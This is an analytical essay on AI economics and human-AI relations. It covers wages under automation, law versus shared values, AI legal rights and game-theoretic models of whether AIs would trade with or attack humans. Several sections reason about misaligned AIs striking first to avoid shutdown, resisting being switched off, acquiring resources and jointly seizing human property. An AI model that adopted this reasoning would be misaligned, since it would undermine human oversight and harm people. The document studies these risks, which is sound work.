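Hanson was still optimistic because he expected people to live on what they owned. If humans keep a constant fraction of all capital, including a claim on what the machines earn, their income grows with the economy. At 45% growth a year, an investment income of $1,000 becomes about $90,000 in ten years, while the $50,000 wage falls to $1,600. In his IEEE Spectrum article, he thought even a small part of this wealth would be enough for humans to live comfortably. An early response, *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009), called this assumption "Everyone a Capitalist".

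Most people own little capital. Hanson estimated that wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. In 1994 he told his readers to diversify by buying shares in mutual funds and real estate, and suggested that people might sell fractions of their future wages to buy them. For people who did not diversify, he thought politicians should tax uploads and their copies rather than ban them, and use the money to compensate people who lost out. He admitted that political systems often fail to arrange such deals, and that this tax would take money from poor copies and give it to relatively rich humans. It would also require politicians to keep listening to people whose work the economy no longer needed.

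To keep a constant fraction of capital, humans would have to reinvest as large a part of their income as other owners do. Hanson expected competition to favour uploads that gave up luxuries and invested for the long term. Humans who lived off their capital would own a shrinking share of the total, and he told those who did not want to be copied to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage". If the human share halved every five years while the economy doubled every 18 months, humans would still get richer, provided nobody took what they owned.

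This depends on the speed of growth. Hanson cited a projection, based on historical trends and with a large margin of error, that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. That has not happened. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI to become far more capable, but they think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4% or 5% more reasonable. They make no forecast for the end of the century, so Hanson could still be right in the long run. But at 5% growth a small holding takes 14 years to double, and many people could lose their wages long before they could live on their investments.

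### Scarce computing power

The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that wages might hold up even if AI becomes better than people at every task, because there would never be enough computing power to use it for all of them. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can provide either $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour, while a human doctor provides $200 worth of care. The AI is five times as productive as the doctor, but using it for medicine means giving up $2,000 worth of engineering to get $1,000 worth of care, so it makes more sense to leave the patients to the human.

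Smith's example assumes that the value of engineering stays fixed. If the supply of computing grows, the best engineering projects will be taken and each further unit of computing will add less. Once another unit adds only $1,000 in engineering, some computing will be used for medicine instead. A human doctor, who does a fifth as much, will then earn a fifth of what the computing earns. If the computing later earns $50 an hour, the doctor will earn $10.

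Some readers expected computing to become very cheap. Smith replied that a richer society would want more of everything AI can make. Its spending would push up the price of AI's best uses, so the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else would keep rising. If he is right, human doctors could become rich. He and these readers disagree about whether a unit of computing keeps its value when computing is abundant.

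Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, stated the optimistic view as a formula. A firm will use workers for a task whenever

*w*/*L* < *c*/*A*

where *w* is the wage, *c* is the cost of a unit of computing, and *L* and *A* are the amounts of the task that a worker and a unit of computing can do. In the earlier example a human cooks 10 meals an hour and a machine 1,000. Humans will do the cooking if an hour of their time costs less than a hundredth as much as an hour of the machine's. If machine time costs $1,000 an hour, a cook can earn almost $10. If it costs $10, the cook can earn almost 10 cents.

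Hendrickson argued that AI cannot take every job merely by getting better at all of them. As it improves, firms want more computing and fewer workers, so wages fall relative to the cost of computing until the inequality holds again for some tasks. He also expected a larger economy to divide work more finely and create new tasks, some suited to people. But in his formula, people stay employed because their relative pay falls. Some wage is always low enough to satisfy the inequality, but it may be too low to live on. As *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out, people could keep a comparative advantage in a handful of tasks at a fraction of today's pay. Hendrickson recognised that comparative advantage would be little comfort to people living at subsistence. He thought the outcome would depend partly on whether firms found it more profitable to automate old tasks or to invent new ones for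 workers.

### When machines can do every task

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) worked out what would eventually happen to wages if computers could do every kind of work and computing power grew without limit. He distinguished bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Supplementary work might include live performance, hospitality and crafts. He proved that computers would eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people might still do some of it alongside them.

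This seems to contradict Ricardo, whose theory suggests that humans and machines should specialise. Restrepo argues that the difference arises because the supply of computing keeps growing and the supply of people does not. If machines made only chips and humans made only meals, the economy would have ever more chips but the same number of meals, so machines have to cook as well. Ricardo's theory also allows a very large country to make both goods, in which case its costs determine the price at which a small country trades.

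With enough machines in the earlier example, a meal would sell for one chip, because that is what it costs a machine to cook one. This is the best price for humans that comparative advantage allows. The cook would earn 10 chips an hour instead of 5, but a machine makes 10 chips in 36 seconds. In general, Restrepo found that a person's wage approaches the value of the computing needed to do the same work:

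wage = value of a unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker

People doing supplementary work that machines have not taken over earn less than this. If they earned more, someone would automate the work.

Restrepo put the capacity of the world's computers at about 10^21 operations per second, a human brain's at 10^15 to 10^18, and the possible long-run capacity of computers at 10^54. If replacing a worker takes as much computing as a brain does, today's computers could replace between a thousand and a million people, so Smith's point about scarcity is strong at this stage. Computing capacity would have to double 13 times to match eight billion brains on the low estimate, and 23 times on the high one. At 10^54, human work would account for less than one part in 10^25 of total computing capacity, and nearly all income would go to the owners of computers.

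Workers could receive a tiny share of income without being poor. Restrepo also proved that total wages would be at least as high as before AI if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A group of workers could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they produced in the old economy. If that would raise output, it would already have happened in a competitive economy, so the group must be earning at least as much as it would there. The result applies to workers as a whole, and people with particular skills could still earn less.

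Restrepo and Hanson reach different conclusions about the level of wages because they make different assumptions about returns to scale. In Restrepo's model, doubling every input doubles output, and the value of a unit of computing settles at a fixed amount above zero. Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%, as might happen if land or some other resource were in fixed supply. The value of computing, and the wage with it, can therefore fall toward zero. If AI also does scientific research in Restrepo's model, better technology makes each unit of computing more productive, and wages rise with it, though more slowly than output.

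The two also differ over customers' preference for human workers. Restrepo assumed that enough computing could make up for anything a machine lacked. He imagined a therapist program that knew its patient perfectly and never tired, and asked whether anyone would still insist on a human. Hanson's high-wage case requires customers who insist on humans and can afford them. Law could also sustain demand for human workers. According to *You are not a horse*, legal rules are likely to keep people working in surgery, aviation and structural engineering for some time, but a human who adds only slightly to what an AI produces alone will not justify a human wage.

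### How wages might fall

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also found that pay depends on whether any task remains that only people can do. Smith described their model when he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026. In his account, workers crowd into a shrinking set of such tasks, and their labour complements the machines as long as any remain. Wages can grow without limit if a few tasks remain for humans, but if machines take over the last one, wages suddenly collapse to a low level above zero, because human labour has become a poor substitute for machines. Innovation could later raise wages again, and shortages of land or energy could lower them.

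Restrepo expects wages to drop suddenly if the obstacle to automation is that people don't know how to automate the work. People whose skills machines cannot yet copy earn a premium, which disappears when someone finds a way to automate those skills. If the obstacle is a shortage of computing power, wages change gradually and total pay rises throughout.

In all of these models, wages can be healthy shortly before they fall. Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, observed that human labour was still doing well in September 2026. That counts against predictions of immediate mass unemployment, but it is consistent with Hanson's model, in which wages rise while machines do a small share of the work. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modelled the years to 2030, including an extreme case in which AI does almost half of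 today's cognitive work. In that case, the economy grows by 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

### The cost of staying alive

Smith argued that comparative advantage protects human jobs if AI is limited by something people do not need, such as computer chips. But people do need energy, and he conceded that if more energy were enough to produce more computing, it might become profitable to let people starve so that AI could expand.

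Suppose energy is the only cost of computing. Nobody will then pay a person more for a day's work than the price of the energy a machine would use to do it. The person can therefore live on the wage only if the machine would use at least as much energy as the person needs to live for a day. The price of energy makes no difference, because it raises the wage and the cost of living in the same proportion. A human body alone uses about 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, and growing food and heating homes takes much more. If a machine could do a day's work with less energy than a person needs to live, the person's wage would not cover their living costs. A participant in the discussion of *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* drew the same conclusion for physical resources in general, arguing that if AI labour needs fewer of them than a living human does, people have a comparative advantage only in theory.

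This is how Smith explains what happened to horses. Feed became cheaper, but stables took up valuable city land and horses needed people to look after them. Cars made better use of that land and labor. He also gives human examples. Farms growing cash crops take most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

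Smith doubts that energy will be the only limit on computing. The cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, according to Rock's law, while energy prices have changed little. Chip factories cannot make food, so their high cost limits AI without taking anything from people and lets wages rise above the price of *m* units of energy. This protection may weaken as machines improve, because much of a factory's cost is the skilled work of building and equipping it, and machines that could do every task could do that work too.

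When he republished the essay, Smith emphasised that he had called well-paid work possible, not certain, and proposed legal limits on the land and energy that data centres can use. Such limits would protect people whatever their work was worth, because they would keep some resources from being used by the machines. Restrepo's guarantee about wages also fails if land or energy is scarce, because his zone without AI would have to compete with everyone else for them. He replied that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor." A farmer who owns her field can live on its crops or rent even if nobody will pay for her work, but a tenant on the same field has to pay whatever the machines would bid for it.

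## The case for relying on shared law rather than shared values

People who live on rent and dividends need everyone else to respect what they own. Hanson's short essay *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) considers how humans might get that respect from machines. He had just attended a workshop that followed the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. Most of the two dozen experts at the workshop agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought it was more important for robots and humans to share a law both could accept, so that they would settle disputes without robbery or revolt.

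Hanson's argument begins with someone who has to leave home and choose another country. That person would be unlikely to seek out a country whose people were short, stupid and sickly, or to study surveys of its citizens' beliefs. They would want friends nearby, buyers for their skills, cheap goods and little danger of losing life or property to thieves. Hanson applies the same standards to the immigrants a country admits, and then to robots, arguing that capable, law-abiding neighbours make good trading partners whatever their values.

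He gave values some weight. Having neighbours with similar tastes can be bad, as when they crowd the same hiking trails, or good, as when shops stock more of the food they all like. Newcomers who can vote might overturn the law, and very unhappy ones might revolt. But he expected peace and productivity to matter far more. People would have little reason to care what robots wanted if the robots got it mainly through voluntary exchange.

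Hanson argued that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, the two will trade work, so people should want robots to be as capable as possible. Later, when humans have few skills to sell, they will be like retirees choosing a country to live in, who mostly need the locals to respect property. If robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, he wrote, our "retirement income" should buy a comfortable but not central place in a very rich world.

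Comparative advantage plays no part in this later period. People could live on their capital even if their work were worthless to the machines, as Hanson had assumed in his growth model. The argument works only if the machines own things and make agreements with each other, use the same law with each other and with people, and cannot rob people without weakening that law for themselves. Machines with different goals would probably need some kind of property and contract, for the reasons Miller and Drexler gave, but the 2009 essay simply assumes that the same law would cover humans.

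### Checking rules and checking values

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, conceded that shared values would be better in principle. It is good to trade with the world economy, but it would be much better if the world economy wanted above all to please you. However, almost everyone would have to trust an AI's builder about what its values are. To judge whether a clever agent is acting on certain values, an observer has to work out what those values recommend in each situation, which a less intelligent observer often can't do. An observer can more easily see whether the agent has kept a simple rule.

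The reply compares AIs with companies, which are also more capable than any one person. It is hard to find out whether a company gave its workers proper toilet breaks, and virtually impossible to find out whether its policy on breaks is the best one according to some agreed set of values. People therefore control companies mostly by law, although they judge their friends by their values. The comparison is a good argument for rules as long as somebody can punish an AI that breaks them, as states can punish companies. The reply accepts that values may matter most if the first AI becomes so powerful, so quickly, that only its programmer has any say.

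One reader of Hanson's essay expected engineers to decide what robots want. If engineers could make robots value obeying the law, the reader saw no reason not to give them other good values too. Hanson's proposal is most useful if engineers have less control than that, because punishment can restrain an agent that does not care about the law. Another reader asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and feared that one would seize power over the rest. This reader thought a shared law could work among many competing robots if it could stop any of them from centralising power.

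### Hanson's answer to fears of extermination

Many of the comments were about robots exterminating humanity. Hanson replied the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, quoting a passage from *If Uploads Come First*. He argued that short people could rise up tonight and kill all the tall people, but they don't, because blond people might be next and because some of their best friends are tall. Violence, he wrote, is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or masters and slaves. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people and to borrow and sell through the same institutions. He warned against banishing them to space, treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily, so the tax on uploads he proposed in the same essay would have to be fairly light.

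In 2009 Hanson explained why a majority rarely robs a minority even when it could. Organising a robbery takes a lot of effort, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. One successful robbery makes the next easier to organise, so everyone who took part has more reason to fear being the next victim. A group with many ties to the rest of society will also hear about the plan early, and its members can retaliate against those who proposed it, suggest robbing someone else or fight back. Their ruin would also hurt the people who deal with them or care about them. He concluded that if robots remained well integrated and gained power gradually and lawfully, they would have no more reason to exterminate humans than people now have to exterminate retirees. A reader objected that genocide had happened very often in the past two hundred years.

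The comparison with retirees also has a weakness. Most workers expect to retire, so a worker who helped rob retirees would be destroying a rule that protects their own savings. Many workers also have retired parents. Machines will never become retired humans, so they lack the workers' self-interest in protecting them. Hanson also mentioned the idle rich, who are a better comparison because most people don't expect to join them.

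*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, another response to Hanson, argues that society's failure to conspire against the elderly or the left-handed tells us little about the power of law, because people would also hold back out of sympathy. A better test is how people treat those they wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities, certain foreigners and the dead. The essay's guess, which is not based on extensive research, is that law usually protects even these groups to some extent, though others often take their property under the guise of justice. If so, machines without sympathy might still obey the law, but humans could expect to lose something.

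### Robbing humans alone

Machines might keep property law among themselves and suspend it for humans. A powerful machine would seem to gain by taking a person's property whenever it was worth more, after subtracting the resources spent taking it, than anything the person might produce with it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that this reasoning applies to one machine facing one person. When many agents have similar power, law is a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. A machine that robbed someone would then have to face all the others.

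To escape punishment, the robbers would have to persuade most of the group, weighted by power, to abandon the commitment at the same moment. Any machine they approached might report them, and might itself face punishment for keeping quiet. This risk would deter selfish machines as well as kind ones.

Fear of being robbed next would deter the machines further. If humans owned 1% of all wealth and the machines divided it in proportion to what they already had, each machine would become about 1% richer. A machine would therefore lose on average if taking part raised its risk of later losing everything by more than one percentage point. If humans owned half of all wealth, each machine would double its holdings and could accept an extra risk of up to 50 percentage points. The shrinking human share that Hanson predicted would therefore make people safer in this respect, because there would be less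 to gain from robbing them.

But the machines might see no added risk to their own property in robbing humans. In game theory, a Schelling point is a choice that people settle on without discussion because each expects the others to do the same. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that the obvious line between humans and machines could become the Schelling point for where the law stops. Each machine would then expect the others to join in, so they would need less of the secret planning that exposes conspirators. If no equally clear line divided the machines, robbing humans would also not suggest that any other group was next. Governments have often taken the property of one ethnic or religious group while protecting everyone else's.

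Humans are easy to tell apart from machines and also much slower. Hanson relied on the victims hearing of the plan in time to retaliate or suggest another target. But the upload he sketched in 1994 thought about 260 times as fast as a person. Machines that fast could fit more than eight months of argument into one day, and most people would learn of the decision only when the machines carried it out.

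Machines would find it harder to rob people if both owned shares in the same companies and lent each other money, because some machines would lose when people were ruined and would have a reason to object. But the other machines could cancel only the shares registered to humans and compensate the machines that lost money. Blurring the distinction between humans and machines would protect people better. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* expresses hope for a wide range of robots and human-machine combinations, and advises against giving humans and robots different laws. Uploads could help, since they would be software with human relatives and memories of human lives. Yet when Hanson asked his students what should happen if he became a robot, they said he should lose all human privileges, and people who agreed would be drawing the distinction themselves.

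The safety of humans also depends on how many powerful machines there are. The law cannot restrain a machine stronger than everyone else combined, or three machines that are together stronger than everyone else and agree to break it. If many machines have similar strength, human weakness matters less, because it is hard to organise a majority against humans. Hanson's argument is strongest in that case, especially if the machines differ from one another as much as they differ from people.

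### Legal rights for AIs

AIs cannot share a system of law with humans if they are only things under that law, and at present an AI is the property of the company that made it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this makes violence more likely. They consider AIs of roughly human ability that plan strategically and are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals humans don't want them to. A company gains by switching off or retraining such an AI, because any work the AI does towards its own goal is wasted for the company. The police and courts would support the company. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. Threatening it with punishment makes little difference, because it already expects to be shut down.

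One account describes the relationship between humans and superhuman AI as a game in which each side can either attack, trying to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| The AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

In Salib and Goldstein's game, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would get 3,000 if they left each other alone. The payoffs are those from Axelrod's tournament multiplied by a thousand, but here neither side can retaliate in a later round, because an attack ends the game. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration and acknowledge that other games might also fit. They used this one because it is the hardest to escape.

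They first test a right not to be deleted or forcibly given new goals. Companies could still make an AI work for them almost all the time. With this right, an AI that obeys while humans exploit it gets 1,500 instead of 0, and humans get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by rebelling, so it does better by obeying, and humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone. Peace is possible, but it depends on the exact numbers. Suppose an attack on a peaceful opponent yields a total of 3,999 instead of 5,000. Peace then fails, because the AI must get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, which adds up to more than the total available.

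Salib and Goldstein also doubt that an AI would believe the promise. Every benefit the right gives the AI takes something from humans, so humans would be tempted to take the right away. The temptation would grow if humans expected AIs to become stronger, because attacking early would then be safer than waiting.

### How contracts change the game

A contract not to attack would be unenforceable, because after a successful attack there would be no court in which to sue. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Without enforcement, each bargain is like a single round of Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma, so neither side delivers and each gets a payoff of 1. If a court can make a cheat pay damages, each side gets 3 by keeping the bargain and only 2 if either breaks it.

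Each trade earns each side only three points, compared with 5,000 for attacking, but the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each has 5,001 points. An attack would end the trading, so Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would rather continue. A right to make contracts benefits the humans who grant it, unlike a right not to be deleted, so they have a reason to keep their word.

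An AI also needs property rights, because otherwise its owner could confiscate whatever it earned. It needs the right to sue for injuries so that people can't threaten it into accepting bad terms. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which used the threat of prosecution to extort money from rich merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign traders, who could not recover debts from a jailed partner, became wary of dealing with Portuguese merchants. The risk of similar losses might make AIs hesitate to rob humans who owed them money. Companies already have all three rights, though they are not human and pursue their own interests.

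Contract rights make peace possible in the model, but not certain. If one side expects the other to attack, it still does better by attacking and getting 1,000 than by offering to trade and getting nothing. Each side has to trust the other enough to begin. If peaceful trade would eventually bring each side 6,000, a party that fears an immediate attack should trade only if it thinks the chance of peace is above one half. If trade would bring 14,000, any chance above one in ten is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that law would help as a Schelling point, by giving both sides the same expectation of how the other will behave.

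The model also leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally mean only that more trades were needed. This is true only of very patient parties. If each trade is worth *δ* times as much as the one before, where *δ* is the discount factor, an endless series of trades is worth

3 / (1 − *δ*)

which is more than 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. If *δ* is 0.999, trading forever is worth 3,000, and attacking pays better however long the series lasts. Frequent trade helps because the parties wait less time for each gain. With one trade a day, a party needs to value gains a year away at about 80% of present ones. With one trade a week, it needs to value them at about 97%.

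Salib and Goldstein also note that cooperation requires an open-ended series of trades. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would plan to attack then instead of collecting a final 3 points. Expecting this, each would want to attack one trade earlier, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier trade, back to the first. An AI that could predict when humans would have nothing left to sell would face the same incentive to attack early. If it could not predict the date, the possibility of further trade might keep the peace for much longer.

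Salib and Goldstein cite studies of human groups as evidence that commerce discourages violence. In one randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A survey of research on trade and conflict between countries found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. In all of these cases, people on each side could still earn a living and hurt the other side, so a machine that did not need or fear humans would face different incentives.

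### AIs that need nothing from humans

Salib and Goldstein exclude the strongest AIs from their argument. They divide AIs into those that humans can reliably control, those that can reliably defeat humanity, and a wide range in between, where law can affect AIs' behaviour. The strongest, they write, "may simply not need anything from humans" and may run no risk by attacking.

A superhuman AI is not necessarily in the strongest group. Salib and Goldstein adopt Smith's argument about scarce computing power, and suggest that an AI wanting only to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers. They also accept his exception for energy, and expect an AI short of energy to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

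They are much less hopeful about property than Hanson, who expected retirees to be safe even though they have nothing to sell. They agree that an AI might buy land or materials from people instead of destroying some of them in a war. But once it has bought everything it can use better than people can, only human work gives it a reason to keep trading. If that work is worthless, they expect the AI to seize whatever is left. They say people could delay this by building a system that would destroy resources the AI values if it took over.

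The difference comes from the number of players. Hanson's argument requires many machines that own separate things and distrust one another. Salib and Goldstein's game has two players, humans and AIs, so the AIs have no property disputes among themselves and need no law to settle them. This may be realistic, as Salib and Goldstein suggest that millions of copies of the first human-level AI, all with the same goals, might act as one decision-maker.

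Barnett (2024), in a forum post also titled *AI Rights for Human Safety*, shared an early version of the paper and said that it matched many of his own thoughts, but he was more hopeful about AIs that no longer need people. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, reports that Barnett argued in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (December 2024) that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. It takes few resources to satisfy people who want only to consume, so an AI with limited goals would gain little by taking what they have.

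In Salib and Goldstein's table, an AI has two reasons to attack. Attacking gets it 1,000 instead of 0 if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. An AI that humans cannot hurt has only the second reason, and only if it wants the resources people use. Barnett's argument therefore works best for an AI whose goals need only limited land and energy. Mohseni accepts the argument for people who care only about consumption. People who also want to be able to correct the AI need it to care about them to some degree, however modest its own goals are.

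### A social contract with machines

In *Against Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Sekatskaya proposes broader rights than Salib and Goldstein do. She argues that an AI told to adopt human values or face destruction will learn to hide its real aims, and that people cannot control a faster and cleverer mind indefinitely. Her alternative is a "Synthetic Social Contract" under which an AI would be a legal person and deleting it would be a crime. It would own its weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves) and the computing power it needs to exist, and nobody could take these away. In return, it would pay taxes and be liable for harm it caused. Sekatskaya wants to introduce the arrangement gradually, as each side shows that it can be trusted.

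The ban on deletion resembles the rights that Salib and Goldstein found fragile, because it protects the AI while burdening humans. Humans' promise would be believable only if they gained something in return, and Sekatskaya expects them to gain scientific and economic abundance. She leaves open how to count AIs that can copy themselves. The answer affects the size of that burden, because if every copy had a right to the computing power it needed, an AI could acquire more property by making more copies.

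Sekatskaya asks why a superintelligence would keep to the contract once it had these rights. It might have come to hold humane values as part of its identity and choose to keep them. If not, she expects self-interest to restrain it. War would endanger the factories and power stations it runs on, and secure coexistence would give it much of what it wanted. She accepts that robots might eventually do all the physical work, but thinks starting a war would still put the AI's survival at risk.

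Sekatskaya also expects there to be many superintelligences, which would use the contract to protect themselves from each other. If one tried to take over, the others would have a reason to stop it and would be fast enough to do so, so policing would not depend on slower humans. This gives humans less protection if the machines agree to rob only humans, because a joint seizure of human property need not threaten any of the machines. She says the contract cannot guarantee peace.

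### Who enforces the law

Mohseni doubts that law can replace alignment, meaning the AI's care for human welfare. Property and contract rights keep the peace only while the AI gains more from further trade than from breaking the rules, and its gains from trade disappear as it stops needing people. Institutions can also protect the weak by ensuring that an attacker would suffer heavy losses. In his bargaining model, this works against an AI that no longer needs humans only while those losses stay large compared with what the AI can produce.

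Some law might still bind the AI after humans had lost all power to reward or punish it, but Mohseni asks who would then enforce that law. If the enforcer is another AI, humans depend on whether that AI cares about them. If the restraint is inside the AI itself, somebody has built a machine that limits what it does to people, which is a form of alignment. Hanson's reader had similarly said that engineers who could make robots value the law could give them other values too. On Mohseni's account, binding law only moves the problem of making AI care about people to the law's enforcer.

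In Hanson's argument, the enforcer could instead be a machine that protects human property because it wants to keep its own. Breaking the law would put everything the machines owned at risk, so they would have more to lose as they grew richer. Mohseni's bargaining results mostly treat the AIs as a single party, which leaves this possibility out. But such a machine would protect people only as long as it believed that robbing them endangered its own property. If it came to see humans as a special case, and people could no longer punish it themselves, they would have no way to hold it to the law.

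## The objection that taking would pay better than trading

Every human uses land, food and energy that a machine could use instead. Sceptics say the defenders of trade forget this when they compare trading with a person only to leaving that person alone. The machine could also remove the person and keep whatever supported them, so trading would be the better choice for the machine only if it brought in more than the person's land and energy would.

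Eliezer Yudkowsky made a version of this point on the extropians' list in 1999. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he criticised the broader habit of assuming that other minds have human instincts, which he called "the curse of futurists". One of his examples was retaliation. Someone who gets punched in the nose wants to punch back before thinking about it, but a young AI might only conclude that it should stand somewhere else next time, or ask the attacker to stop wanting to punch it. Yudkowsky also imagined an AI that controls a city's traffic and treats congestion as bad in itself, without knowing why people dislike it. It might run over pedestrians to speed up the traffic while bearing them no ill will.

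People who expect a machine to treat them fairly because they treated it fairly may be relying on a human instinct. The machine would have to work out whether fair dealing served its own goals, without anger to make it attack people or sympathy to stop it.

### Why a machine would want what people own

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the objection a more general basis in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would develop certain "drives", or tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them, including a drive to acquire resources. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being switched off, because it could not play chess while off. It would also seek more space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost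 any goal, and would have no particular reason to care whom it hurt in getting them.

Omohundro started from the same economics as the defenders of trade. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste money driving in circles, and others can exploit the inconsistency. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them, until it behaved like the rational agent of economic theory. The defenders of trade expect this agent to buy what it needs, but Omohundro expected it to consider every other method too. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) lists "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". According to the paper, a machine that acquires resources early can also use them for longer and keep others from getting them. This makes trade less attractive if it brings in only a little each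 day.

### What a human's land is worth to a machine

In the earlier example, a machine that can make 1,000 chips an hour gains 5 chips by buying 10 meals from a human at half a chip each instead of cooking them itself. If the land and energy supporting the human could run one hundredth of another such machine, they would produce 10 chips an hour.

| What the machine does | Chips per hour | Meals per hour |
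|---|---|---|
| Ignores the human | 990 | 10 |
| Buys 10 meals from the human | 995 | 10 |
| Takes the human's land and energy | 1,000 | 10 |

Leaving aside losses from conflict, the machine gains more by taking than by trading if the human's resources could run more than 0.5% of a machine. The human could raise this threshold by offering to cook for less. At a tenth of a chip per meal, which would leave the human no better off than working alone, the machine would gain 9 chips from trade, and the threshold would rise to 0.9%. Even free meals would save the machine only 10 chips, so above 1% it would gain more by taking, however little the human charged for cooking.

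The human's position gets worse as the machine improves. If the machine becomes ten times faster at both tasks and uses no more energy, an hour of trade still brings it 5 chips, but a hundredth of a machine now makes 100 chips in that hour. Taking then yields more than trading if the human's resources could run more than 0.05% of a machine. People also need rest. A human who cooks for eight hours a day brings the original machine 40 chips, while a hundredth of that machine running day and night makes 240.

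In the Foresight Institute's *Do we need Friendly AI?*, the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall proposed keeping people useful by building robots whose minds differ enough from ours that they are relatively good at different tasks. Comparative advantage would then still apply after they surpassed us at everything. The futurist Michael Anissimov called the idea "wildly naive". The example suggests that it could work for a time. If the machine could make 1,000 chips an hour but cook only 10 meals, buying those meals for 5 chips would save it an hour and leave it 995 chips better off. Taking the cook's land would gain it only 10 chips an hour, so trading would pay better. The cook would be safe until somebody, possibly the robots themselves, built a robot that cooked well.

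The example leaves out the damage and expense of a fight, the machine's chance of losing it, the reaction of other machines and the cost of building the extra hundredth of a machine. It also leaves out renting. If the machine paid 8 chips an hour for the land, the human would earn more than by cooking, and the machine would still gain 2 chips an hour without a fight. But the human would then need somewhere else to live, and machines might bid just as much for every other plot.

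The figure of one hundredth is invented, and it may be too favourable to the human. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the sunlight on a square metre of land at about 10 million joules a day. At that rate, the world's roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland per person receive about 230 kilowatts on average. Solar panels that captured a fifth of this would supply 46 kilowatts, several hundred times what a human body uses. A machine would have to use more than 9,000 kilowatts for 46 kilowatts to run less than 0.5% of it, and the machine in the example does the work of only 100 cooks.

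### The chance of losing

Taking is less attractive if the attempt might fail. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, considered AIs that are indifferent to humans and might defeat them, but could not be confident of doing so. He argued that the drives Omohundro described are less dangerous in such AIs than in very powerful ones. Whether such an AI would attack depends on how its expected benefit from cooperating compares with what it would get from a successful attack and from a failed one.

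Let *C* be the value of cooperation to the AI, *S* the value of a successful attack and *F* the value of a failed one. If *p* is the chance of success, attacking is worth more on average when

*p* > (*C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to an AI and a failed one is worth 0. If cooperation is worth 10, the AI should attack when its chance of winning is above 10%. If people raise the value of cooperation to 60, it should attack only when that chance is above 60%. Shulman therefore proposed two precautions for people who cannot build reliably safe AIs. They could build AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and make believable commitments that bring the rewards of cooperation closer to those of a successful attack.

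*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) develops the first precaution, proposing that AIs be trained to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would rather have $40 for certain than an even chance of $100, even though the gamble is worth $50 on average. The hope is that such an AI, if it turned out to be misaligned, would accept a modest payment rather than risk a rebellion.

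The effect can be large. Suppose an attack would win everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, and people offer the AI a quarter of everything to keep the peace. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would attack if its chance of success was above 25%. An AI that values them by their square root would attack only if its chance was above 50%.

Both precautions require people to give up more as the AI grows more confident of winning. With a 99% chance of success, the AI that values resources in proportion would want 99% of everything, and even the one that values them by their square root would want 98%. An AI whose goal required only limited resources would settle for much less, but designers would have to give it such a goal and make sure it kept it. The losses from conflict are therefore a good reply to the sceptics when the AI is only somewhat stronger than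 people or unsure of its strength, but a superhuman AI may be much stronger and sure of it.

### A model of an indifferent machine

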